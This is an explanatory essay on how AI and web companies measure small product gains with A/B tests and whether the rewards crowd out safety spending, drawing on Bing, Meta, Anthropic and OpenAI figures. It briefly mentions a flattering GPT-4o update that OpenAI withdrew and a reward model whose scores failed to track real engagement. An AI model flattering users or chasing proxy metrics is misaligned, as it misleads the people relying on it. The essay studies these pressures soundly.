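# How the returns on marginal model improvements shape safety investment inside AI firms

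## What counts as a small model improvement, and how do firms measure it?

Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually keep changing a model after its release. They reword its instructions, shorten the wait for a reply and retrain it on fresh conversations. A marginal improvement is the gain from one more change of this kind, rather than from a new generation of model. These gains are often less than one percent of whatever the company measures, but a company with hundreds of millions of users may still earn a good deal from them. The same companies also make safety investments, which means they spend money, staff time and computing power, and accept delays, to reduce the harm a model may do. Engineers and chips are scarce in every AI company, so the rewards for small improvements might lead companies to devote fewer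 of them to safety. Whether this happens is hard to establish, and the first step is to understand how a company detects that a change has made its product half a percent better.

### From random assignment to release

The standard method is the A/B test, an experiment in which a firm shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. Suppose a chatbot company wants to test whether its model should end each answer by offering a next step, such as turning the answer into a table. It randomly assigns each user to either the current version (the control) or the new one (the treatment), and users keep the same version throughout the test. The company logs what both groups do and compares the averages after a week or two. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in every other respect, so a difference too large to put down to chance is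 an effect of the change.

Without random assignment, firms can badly misread the same logs. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) give an example from Microsoft's Office 365 in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on such experiments. Subscribers who see more error messages and crashes cancel less often, because heavy users run into more errors and are also the least likely to leave.

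*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft tests a trained model before releasing it. Copilot is a programming assistant that suggests edits while a developer types, and the team wanted one model to replace three. They saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps and tried each copy on 19 cases, hand-picked from failures that staff had noticed in earlier versions. Promising copies went through four larger sets of automated tests, and then to colleagues who used them in their own work. Only copies that passed these stages reached an A/B test on a small fraction of Copilot's users, which usually ran for at least seven days. The team decided in advance, in writing, which metrics should improve and which must not get worse. In the first phase of the project, the time before a suggestion appeared fell by 6.77%, with no statistically significant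 loss in the number of suggestions developers accepted, meaning that chance could plausibly explain any drop. The team's policy was to delay a release if the results were too uncertain to rule out harm.

### What the company counts

The overall evaluation criterion is the metric, or weighted set of metrics, that a company uses to decide whether to release a tested change. For the chatbot, it might be how many days a week a user sends a message. Kohavi, Tang and Xu want a criterion that a company can measure within a week or two and has reason to believe drives its long-term goals. Profit does not meet the second requirement, because raising prices increases profit at once but may drive customers away later.

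*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures Meta used to evaluate updates to the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. "Engagement breadth" is the share of days in the test period on which a user engaged with the product, averaged over all users. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Meta tested every model update on both measures for a week, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

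A guardrail metric is one that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever else the change improves. The chatbot company might reject any change that makes the model refuse more harmless questions, no matter how many more messages users send. Kohavi, Tang and Xu compare guardrail metrics to passenger safety on a cruise ship whose owners are experimenting with the food and lighting. The owners should not make the ship less safe, however much the food improves.

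How much protection a guardrail gives depends on whether a change passes by default or must be shown to do little harm. Under the Copilot team's basic rule, a change passes if the test finds no significant worsening. But the smaller or shorter the test, the more harm it can miss, so the team also looks at the range of uncertainty around each result. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) analyses a stricter approach, the non-inferiority test, in which a change passes only if the data show that any worsening is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The margin is the most worsening the company has agreed to accept. If it is wide, a change can pass even though the data clearly show that it made things worse, so the paper recommends running a second test that looks for deterioration directly.

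Most of these numbers are proxy metrics, measurable quantities that stand in for what matters. A company may want its chatbot to benefit people, but it can only count things like messages, return visits and clicks on a thumbs-up button. If users send more messages when the chatbot offers a next step, they may have got more done, or the first answer may have been incomplete and they had to ask again. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's automated tests "as a proxy for how useful our model is for our users", and lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the things the company looks at in A/B tests.

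Firms can also use one proxy to predict another. Meta could not train a model on engagement directly, so Nie and colleagues trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two replies a human rater would find more engaging, and used its scores to train the chatbot. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored one new version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In the A/B test, however, engagement breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The test showed that the reward model's scores did not match engagement in this case, but because it measured only engagement, it could not show whether engagement matched the user's benefit.

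### How many users it takes to detect a small gain

People vary, and two random groups will differ a little even if they get identical products. To pick out a small effect from this variation a company needs many users, and a rule of thumb gives the number:

n ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, σ² is the variance of the metric (how much it differs from one user to the next), and Δ is the smallest change the company wants to detect. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for the industry's default settings of 5% significance and 80% power. At 5% significance, a change with no effect will produce a false alarm one time in twenty. With 80% power, the test will detect a real effect of size Δ four times in five.

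The 16 comes from those two settings. The difference between the averages of two groups of size n has a variance of 2σ²/n. The square root of that variance is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. To meet both settings, Δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.80² × σ²/Δ², or about 15.7σ²/Δ², and practitioners round the 15.7 up to 16.

If retention, the share of users who come back within a given period, is 50%, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because each user either returns or does not. A 1% relative improvement would move retention from 50% to 50.5%, so Δ is 0.005. The rule gives 16 × 0.25 / 0.005² = 160,000 users per group, or 320,000 in all. Because Δ is squared, detecting an improvement one tenth as large, from 50% to 50.05%, takes a hundred times as many users, or 16 million per group.

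Only very large platforms can detect effects that small, and some do. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test on Kuaishou, a video app with more than 400 million daily users, in which a new ranking model raised a seven-day retention measure by 0.048%. The uncertainty range was 0.01% to 0.09%, so the test gave much stronger evidence that there was a gain than of how big it was. In *SERM* (2026), a retrained search model raised 14-day retention by 0.0359%.

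Tests that are too small for the effect a company is looking for can mislead it, because the results that reach statistical significance tend to be flukes or exaggerations. Kohavi and colleagues re-examined a published finding that rounded buttons raised click-through rates by 55%, which came from an experiment with 919 visits. The rule of thumb for sample size implies that detecting even a 2% effect on that website would have taken 516,325 users per group. Their own three experiments, with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each, estimated the effect at 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

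Retention among paying customers of AI services is harder to study than the 50% example suggests. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card transactions of 174 million US consumers and found that the major AI providers keep between 20% and 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next. At 20% retention, detecting the same 1% relative improvement takes 640,000 users per group. Yearly retention also takes a year to observe, which is too long for a product team to wait before deciding on a change as small as a button. This is a large part of why companies instead measure whether people return within seven days, and hope that it predicts whether customers will still be paying a year later.

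### Tweaks, updates and generations

The smallest changes alter a setting, the interface or the system prompt (the standing instructions the company places before every conversation), but not the model itself. They are easy to make and quick to undo, and they suit A/B tests well because only one thing differs between the two groups. A small change can still have a large effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that in April 2026 the company added a line to its programming tool's system prompt telling the model to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers, in most cases, to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations then found a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. Two other changes had hurt the product that spring, and the company found the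 first complaints hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback.

A retrained update is a medium-sized improvement. The company trains the existing model further and releases the result, often under the same name. OpenAI calls these "mainline updates" and released five major ones for GPT-4o in about a year, each combining adjustments that it had first tested separately. Meta also releases updates of this kind. Nie and colleagues report on eight versions after the public launch, seven of which raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These gains are much larger than the usual effect of a change on a mature website, which Kohavi and colleagues put at under one percent, probably because the product was young and still had much to fix. An A/B test can compare the old model with the new one as a whole, but it can't isolate which adjustment caused the difference.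 Adjustments that each looked good alone may also combine badly, as OpenAI suspects happened in a flattering update that it withdrew in April 2025.

Companies can measure the value of minor improvements most precisely, because A/B tests capture only part of the value of a new generation of model. A company can split its existing users between the old generation and the new, but Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn that radical changes may need longer and larger experiments because people take time to change their habits. Such experiments also miss much of the commercial effect. Egan and colleagues found that customers switch providers more around major model releases, and an experiment on existing users excludes those who arrive from a rival because of the new model. Companies therefore judge a generation mostly by benchmarks, expert testers and, afterwards, sales. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and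 Luna* presents the two models, released in September 2026, through their results in professional work, factuality, coding and computer use.

### Four kinds of safety investment

Four kinds of safety work need separate treatment because they differ greatly in whom they protect and in whether they would show up in any product metric.

- Product safety that users notice: fewer invented facts, say, or better answers to someone in distress.
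- Safeguards against misuse, such as filters and account bans that stop people from using a model for fraud or cyberattacks. Most of those protected are not the company's customers.
- Research on alignment and catastrophic risk. Alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend; the catastrophic risks include help with biological weapons and loss of human control.
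- Evaluation and oversight, meaning tests before release, monitoring afterwards, and people with the authority to stop a launch.

Kinds of safety work overlap. A test for biological weapons risk, for example, is an evaluation that also draws on research into catastrophic risk. Whether failing a test stops a release matters more for a company's behaviour than how the test is classified. In 2025, OpenAI had such launch-blocking evaluations mainly for direct harms by malicious users, and it used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress.

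A company also loses revenue, and perhaps its lead over a rival, when it holds back a finished model for a month or offers it only to vetted customers. This loss doesn't appear in any safety team's budget, but it can easily exceed the cost of the testing itself.

### The chain of claims

The worry that small improvements crowd out safety combines several claims. The first is that small improvements are very profitable. For example, a new layout for ad headlines earned Microsoft's search engine Bing over $100 million a year. The second is that companies will therefore favour work whose gains they can measure, and will assign engineers and computing power to it. The third is that both the training process and the teams that build the models will then raise proxy metrics without delivering what those metrics are meant to measure. The last is that safety work will get fewer engineers and less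 computing power than it otherwise would, because A/B tests seldom detect rare harms or harms to people who don't use the product.

Each step could be false even if the one before it is true. A company might earn a lot from small gains and spend part of it on safety. Its guardrails might still hold. Customers might pay more for a safer model, in which case the profit motive would favour at least some safety work. The step from profitable small gains to smaller safety budgets is the hardest to check, because no AI company has published what its tested changes earned alongside what its safety teams requested and received.

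## How much money have small changes made at web companies?

Web companies have published more than AI companies about what their tested changes earned. The best-documented cases come from Bing, because Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's work on experiments, wrote about them at length. Bing sells ads next to its search results, so a test can measure revenue directly.

### The ad headline and other Bing experiments

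In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested lengthening the headlines of Bing's ads by joining each one to the line of text below it. The work would take an engineer a few days. Kohavi and Thomke (2017) report in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* that the idea was one of hundreds and managers gave it a low priority. It waited for more than six months, until an engineer saw how little code it needed and started an A/B test.

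Within hours, the new headlines were earning so much that they triggered an automatic alert. These alerts usually point to a bug, such as one that bills advertisers twice, but this time the gain was real. Revenue rose by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, which was more than any earlier idea had made Bing. Bing's main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse.

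Microsoft repeated the experiment several times over a long period, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, so the result was very unlikely to be a fluke. The annual figure is still a projection, and it would be too high if users gradually learned to ignore the longer ads. In the Microsoft slides *A/B Testing at Scale*, Dmitriev notes that Google found significant learning effects when it varied the number and quality of its ads. Bing's long-term experiments showed little or no such effect.

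In *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2013) credit Bing's testing system with adding hundreds of millions of dollars to annual revenue. Two small changes, which took a few days each, brought in about $100 million a year apiece. One of them was probably the headline change, so it should not be counted as a third success. Kohavi and colleagues estimate that the system saved similarly large amounts by stopping Bing from releasing features that senior people had been excited about but that proved harmful.

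Bing also used tests to decide how much to spend on speed. Managers wanted to know whether three, ten or fifty people should work on showing search results faster. Because slowing a search engine down is easier than speeding it up, Microsoft added small artificial delays for some users and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. Each 100 milliseconds of delay lowered revenue by 0.6%. Bing's revenue had passed $3 billion a year, so a speedup of 100 milliseconds would be worth $18 million annually, which Kohavi and Thomke point out is enough to pay for a sizable team. The calculation assumes that a speedup would gain as much as a delay of the same length lost. The test also helped set a release rule, under which Bing held back any new feature that slowed results by more than a few milliseconds until engineers had won the time back elsewhere.

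In 2013 Bing tried slightly darker blues and greens in its search result titles and a slightly lighter black in the captions. Users found what they wanted more often and more quickly. Designers doubted the result because the difference was barely visible, so Microsoft ran the test again with 32 million users and got similar numbers. It projected a gain of more than $10 million a year.

Spending more on a change did not reliably bring in more revenue. Microsoft spent over $25 million on a panel that showed content from Facebook and Twitter beside Bing's search results, but the panel barely changed engagement or revenue.

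### How often a tested idea succeeds

Most tested ideas fail. Across Microsoft, about a third improved their target metric, a third made no detectable difference, and a third made it worse. The success rate is lower on products that engineers have already tuned for years. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects success rates from several companies, counting a success as a true improvement in the overall evaluation criterion. The right-hand column below gives the paper's estimate of how many winning tests are false alarms, which the next part explains.

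| Company | Ideas that succeed | Winning tests that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft as a whole | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

These are rough figures, since companies count successes differently and never know the true rate.

The typical success is also small. In their 2026 article on rounded buttons, Kohavi and colleagues report that Airbnb's search team ran 250 experiments in a year and a half and raised bookings per visitor by 6% in total. The average successful experiment added 0.3%. At a success rate of 8%, about 20 experiments would have succeeded, and their gains would add up to roughly 6%. A 6% gain is valuable to a company of Airbnb's size, but the team ran more than 200 failed experiments to achieve it.

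Successes like the ad headline are much rarer. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, and *Introduction and Motivation* says a simple change brings such a large improvement only once every few years. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi says perhaps one in 500 of Bing's experiments produces a breakthrough, presumably counting smaller improvements as breakthroughs too.

The headline test is therefore a poor guide to what the next small change will earn. People retell it because it is extreme, and hardly anyone writes about the thousands of tests that found nothing. To work out what testing earns on average, a company has to count the engineering time spent on the failures as well as the occasional $100 million win. Bing's testing still paid for itself many times over by Microsoft's account, but mostly because each test cost little and Bing ran so many.

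### Why winning tests overstate their effects

Some changes that win their tests do nothing. If a company tests 1,000 ideas and 100 of them work, tests with 80% power will detect 80 of those 100. At 5% significance, 2.5% of the 900 useless ideas will look like gains by chance (another 2.5% will look like losses), which adds about 22 false winners. The company then has about 102 winners, of which 22% are false.

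In general, if π is the share of ideas that do nothing, α is the chance that a useless idea appears to win, and 1 − β is the power of the test, the share of winners that are false is

απ / [απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)]

Small tests make this worse. With 20% power, the company detects only 20 of its 100 good ideas but still gets 22 false winners, so more than half of its winners are false.

Changes that do work tend to look better in tests than they are. Suppose a new layout truly raises revenue by 0.1%, and the standard error of the test is also 0.1%. The measured gain has to be nearly 0.2% to reach significance, so whenever this layout wins a test, its measured gain is at least about twice the true one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It applies to any process that picks the best results from a noisy set, because results inflated by luck are more likely to be picked.

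Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer describe a case even more extreme than the rounded buttons. One page design apparently raised conversions (visits that end in a desired action, such as a purchase) by 337%, but the test had only 157 visitors. The three had never seen a gain near that size in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking.com, Amazon and Microsoft.

*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) shows how a company can correct for the winner's curse by comparing each result with those of its past experiments. The size of the correction depends on how common large effects are. If nearly all ideas have tiny effects but a few have enormous ones, the company should heavily reduce its estimate of a modest gain, since the gain was probably luck. It should leave a very large gain from a large test almost unchanged, because luck rarely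 produces a result that extreme. By this reasoning, the ad headline's 12% may be closer to the truth than many of the 0.3% gains that companies routinely report.

### Many cheap tests or a few large ones

The best way for a company to run its tests also depends on how common enormous effects are. Bing screened ideas first and then ran a very large test of each one that passed. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) show in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that this approach is right if most of the total gain comes from ordinary ideas. If most of the gain comes from a few rare and unpredictable successes, it is better to try many more ideas in smaller tests.

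In their model, a company decides how to divide a fixed number of test users among its ideas. Each idea has a true effect that the company does not know. A test on n users shows that effect plus random noise of typical size σ/√n. The company then releases every idea whose expected effect is positive, given the test result and what it knows about ideas in general.

A "fat tail" means that very large effects are rare, but much less rare than a bell curve would imply. In the model, the chance that an idea's effect is larger than x falls in proportion to x^−a, where a is the tail coefficient. A smaller a means a fatter tail. Effects above a given large size are eight times as common as effects above twice that size if a is 3, but only 2.2 times as common if a is 1.15.

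The dividing line is a = 3, and a shortcut shows why. A small test can reliably detect only effects that are several times larger than its noise, which means effects above some cut-off proportional to 1/√n. Adding up the value of all the effects beyond that cut-off gives

value of a test ∝ n^((a − 1)/2)

and so the value of one more user is proportional to n^((a − 3)/2). When a is below 3, the exponent is negative and each additional user is worth less than the one before. The company should then spread its users over many ideas, because even a small, noisy test will catch a giant. When a is above 3, additional users are worth more and more at first. There are few giants to catch, and a small test is too noisy to change the company's mind about an ordinary idea, so it makes sense to concentrate users on a few ideas.

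The economists used about 1,500 of Bing's experiments on search ranking and page design to find out which case applied to it. *A/B Testing*, an earlier draft (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), reports that the average test had about 19 million users and lasted 11 days. The main metric was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Most results were within a few hundredths of a percent of zero, but the largest was a gain of 1.5%. Practitioners at Bing valued a 1% improvement in this metric at hundreds of millions of dollars, so even 0.1% was worth a good deal of engineering work. The average idea was very slightly harmful, so releasing all of them would have made the search engine worse.

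The draft estimates the tail coefficient for this metric at 1.15, far below 3. The 2019 overview uses a later estimate of about 1.31 and also cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay. *The inequality of A/B testing*, an article in a marketing newsletter, quotes *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* as finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains.

According to the draft, Bing could have increased its expected gains by 18.49% by testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users. The shortcut formula gives nearly the same answer. With 20% more tests, each has 1/1.2 as many users and is worth (1/1.2)^0.075, or 98.6%, as much as before, so the total gain is 1.2 × 0.986, or about 1.18, times as large. Bing could have found the extra ideas by dropping the screening that kept some of them from being tested. That fits the history of the ad headline, which managers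 had ranked too low to bother with.

This advice holds for metrics that respond quickly. For Bing's two measures of long-term engagement, the estimated coefficients were 4 and 3.79, which would favour large tests, although the uncertainty was considerable. Bing's engineers thought the long-term measures were more important, but they based most release decisions on the short-term ones because tests could seldom detect any change in the long-term ones. The economists also warn against extending their results to newer or smaller products, and AI chatbots are much newer than Bing was at the time.

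The second reason is that the model leaves out what happens to users during a test, on the grounds that the gains after release are so much larger. Dmitriev lists protecting users as one of the main challenges of testing at Microsoft's scale. The more ideas a company tries, the more bugs and bad ideas reach users, and the less attention staff can give to each test. Microsoft responded by starting tests on few users and shutting down bad tests automatically. Automatic shutdown works only for harms that quickly show up in a metric.

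### Does constant testing make companies timid?

Kohavi and Thomke think most progress online comes from hundreds or thousands of minor improvements, so they are not much worried that a company that judges every idea by a two-week test might stop attempting anything that takes longer to pay off. Bing found dozens of changes a month that raised revenue, and together these increased its revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year. Its share of searches on personal computers in the United States rose from 8% in 2009 to 23% by 2017. Kohavi and Thomke credit Bing's profitability and growth in share mainly to these changes and to hundreds of others a month that made users more satisfied. But Microsoft also made Bing the default search engine in its own browser, and nobody can observe how Bing would have done without the tests.

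Even so, Kohavi's slides advise companies to guard against incrementalism by making some big bets. They add that a feature a competitor has already tested and released is more likely to succeed than a new idea, because it has passed one test. A manager who wants a high success rate can therefore get one by copying, but the company may end up with a product much like its rival's.

Research on start-ups points the other way. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, tracked when young technology companies began to use A/B testing software and how they did afterwards. The relatively few that adopted it had more page views and introduced more new product features. Among adopters, younger companies failed sooner and older ones were more likely to grow large. The 2022 version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, puts the improvement in performance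 at 30% to 100% after a year of use.

This is evidence against the worry, because if testing made start-ups timid, we would expect fewer new features and fewer extreme outcomes. It is weaker evidence than an A/B test would give, because the companies chose whether to adopt the software. Founders who were about to expand, or who were better managers, may have been more likely to buy it. The start-up studies also do not cover companies like Bing, which have a large existing business to protect and can earn millions from a change of 0.1%. The worry about incrementalism is most plausible for those companies.

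### Meta's ad models

Meta has reported the largest recent gains of this sort. Its revenue comes almost entirely from ads, and it uses machine-learning models to choose which ads each user sees. On an earnings call in July 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said a new ad recommendation model had raised conversions by roughly 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. In January 2026, finance chief Susan Li told investors further improvements had raised clicks on Facebook ads by 3.5% and conversions on Instagram by more than 1% in the last quarter of 2025.

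Meta's ad revenue in 2025 was about $196 billion, so a 1% increase would add nearly $2 billion a year. A 1% rise in conversions may not raise revenue by 1%, because that depends on how much more advertisers are willing to pay. Meta announced these figures to investors without sample sizes or ranges of uncertainty, and it had a strong incentive to pick the most impressive ones.

Meta's gains also took far more resources to produce than Bing's. Bing's headline change took one engineer a few days. Li said Meta had doubled the number of graphics processors it used to train its main ad model in that quarter. When revenue is this large, using a great deal of computing power for an improvement of one or two percent can be profitable, and the same kind of chip could also train or test a chatbot.

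## What is a better model worth to an AI company?

Meta can put a dollar figure on a better ad model because it sells ads and can count the clicks. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, and neither has published how much a tested model change earned. The evidence on what a better model is worth to them comes from financial reports and economists' studies of how customers choose between models.

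### New versions and Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. Revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Model versions Anthropic had released in the six months to September 30 reportedly brought in over 80% of that revenue.

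The 80% overstates the return on improving the models, which is the difference between what Anthropic earned and what it would have earned by continuing to sell its old versions. Much of the money would have come in either way. Existing customers routinely move their work to the newest version, and Anthropic eventually stops serving the old ones. The market is also growing so fast that the latest versions are on sale when customers are spending the most.

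*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how fast model versions lose their share of spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can buy access to models from nearly every AI company. It reconstructs weekly sales of 358 versions from February 2024 to October 2026. The typical version near the frontier lost half its share of spending in the 12 weeks after its launch period, and a year later it had about 4% of that share left. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of the marketplace's revenue in early 2025. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, although its price never changed.

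Turnover at this rate can account for most of Anthropic's 80%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier version's share shrinks by about 7% a week. If a company releases versions at a steady pace and its overall share stays constant, versions less than *a* weeks old bring in a fraction 1 − e^(−0.07*a*) of its revenue. A version released on April 1 was 13 weeks old at the start of the third quarter and 26 weeks old at the end. The fraction averages 74% over that period, so a company that only kept pace with its rivals would report a figure not far below Anthropic's.

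*Anthropic*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra, reports net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure normally compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. Anthropic's existing customers were thus spending about nine times as much as before. They had clearly found more uses for the models, but the figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from better models, from new products such as the programming tool Claude Code, or from businesses getting used to AI.

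A company can also have very high net revenue retention while losing many of its customers. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year accounted for 74% of Anthropic's revenue. Growth in their spending could easily offset the loss of millions of the roughly 40 million smaller customers. The 900% figure is therefore compatible with Egan and colleagues' finding that AI providers lose more than half of their individual subscribers each year.

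Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers' AI use falls seasonally in the third quarter. Price cuts and discounts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that they cost about $600 million, and without them growth would still have been about 52%.

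OpenAI had similar trouble in the autumn. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The sources largely blamed GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) draws the same connection.

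Observers offered these explanations after the fact, and a company that grows by 144% in one quarter is bound to slow down. But in both cases the company had newer models to sell, and observers thought it suffered because customers had expected more or could get better models elsewhere.

### How quickly customers switch

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of OpenRouter's models for three months in early 2025, around three major releases. Use of each new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users mostly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not especially capable, became popular without any visible loss to its competitors. Fradkin interprets this as growth in the market. The study has no control group, so another event in the same weeks, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, could have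 produced the same pattern.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended this work to December 2025. The leading model on OpenRouter usually held its place for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models at the end of the period had been on sale in February. In records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% two years later. Most of these firms still did over 90% of their work with one model, which suggests that they were trying out the others rather than dividing the work.

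Switching takes time even on OpenRouter, where a developer can change models by editing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers complete half of their eventual move in about five and a half weeks. Buyers have to test the new model on their work first, and may have to adapt their software to it.

The evidence is less clear on whether those customers go to rivals or to the same company's newer models. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of a version's losses in its first year to rivals' newer models, and only 10% to 14% to the same company's. In Fradkin's Claude example, nearly all of the loss went to the successor. The two findings may be compatible, because a successor takes over within weeks while rivals' releases add up over the year. But the four-fifths estimate also depends on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that versions more than 26 weeks old have constant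 appeal. With a 52-week cutoff, the rivals' share falls to 53%. Allowing for customers who prefer to stay with one company raises the successors' share to about a third.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they chose a marketplace that makes switching easy. Its data don't cover large businesses with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly, or people who use ChatGPT and Claude through the companies' own apps. Those companies usually make a new version the default in their apps on the day of release, so a rapid move to it is weak evidence of what users want.

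### How much capability and price matter

The closest thing to a measured return on a small improvement comes from Zhang and colleagues' model of demand. They placed each version on a single scale of capability, based on its benchmark results, and estimated how its share of use depended on capability, price, speed and the company that made it. For a small improvement, the result is roughly

change in share (%) ≈ 2.74 × (1 − *s*) × change in capability × 100

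where *s* is the share the version already has and the unit of capability is one standard deviation across models. The models that customers use gain about one such unit a year. A gain of 0.02 units, or about a week of progress, would therefore raise the use of a version with a small share by a little over 5%.

Zhang and colleagues found this large effect by comparing different models, not by improving one and observing the result. Models with high benchmark scores may also be more reliable, in which case the estimate would include the effect of reliability as well as capability. The estimate changed by only 5% when they allowed each company's reputation to vary by quarter. The formula also assumes that customers respond to tiny differences in proportion to large ones. Nobody has tested whether developers notice a difference of 0.02 units.

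Customers care about capability much more for some uses than for others. The estimates in the right-hand column below come from data up to May 2025. Estimates for the whole period to October 2026 are lower for every use, partly because the later data leave out less popular models.

| Use | Part of OpenRouter's classified use | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share | Extra use from 0.01 units of capability |
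|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 3.0% |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 2.1% |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 2.2% |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks | 1.5% |
| Translation | 0.9% | no measurable loss | 1.8% |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 0.5% |

Demirer and colleagues found a similar divide. On an index where the best model scored above 0.7, the average was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. They conclude that for many uses, the extra intelligence of the best models does not justify the higher price. A company whose customers mostly write software has much more to gain from a slightly better model than one whose customers translate documents.

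AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% lower price per token brings about 11% more use. They compared different hosts of the same open-source model, which anyone with enough chips can download and run, as prices changed from day to day. Customers can switch hosts and keep the same model, so demand across the whole market should respond less to a general fall in prices. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's data, also finds that overall demand responds little to price, although cheap models attract many hobbyists.

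Zhang and colleagues compared different models and found a price response of only about 7%. This is probably too low, because expensive models may have strengths that benchmarks don't measure, and a company facing so weak a response could earn more by raising its prices. If we take their estimates at face value, an improvement of 0.1 units attracts as many customers as cutting the price by a third.

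Customers will still leave expensive models if the price difference is large enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites research showing that closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can offer, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US companies handled 23% of tokens, though their total use was still rising.

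### Being better and being ahead

A company can improve its model and earn almost nothing from it if its rivals improve theirs by the same amount. Suppose it has 20% of a market, its main rivals together have 70%, and minor models have the remaining 10%. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate, an improvement of 0.05 units has very different effects depending on who makes it:

- If only the company improves, its share rises by about 11%.
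- If the company and its main rivals all improve, its share rises by little more than 1%, all of it at the expense of the minor models.
- If only the main rivals improve, the company's share falls by about 9%.

In this example, companies are rewarded mostly for being ahead, and a company that doesn't improve its model loses out even though the model works as well as before. The example leaves out market growth, which may reward every company for better models. Growth has offset much of the loss. In its first year, the typical frontier version lost about nine tenths of its share of use on OpenRouter, but its revenue fell by only 8% because total customer spending grew about twelvefold.

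Zhang and colleagues calculate that at least three quarters of what companies spend on new versions replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete. The knowledge, data and methods behind a version keep their value longer. When a new release puts a company ahead of the other leading developers, its lead shrinks by half in about 12 to 17 months.

This race benefits customers, who get better models every year. Zhang and colleagues argue that companies probably invest too little in capability, because customers receive much of the benefit without paying for it. But their calculation includes only benefits and harms to AI companies and their customers, and counting harm to anyone else could reverse the conclusion.

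In the same economic model, each release has a fixed cost, which includes evaluation, safety work and setting up the servers. Even in a race, the company therefore saves up small gains in capability until the extra profit justifies that cost, so a higher cost means larger and less frequent releases. By the same reasoning, the company should release a new line in the system prompt at once, because releasing it costs very little.

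### What 1% is worth

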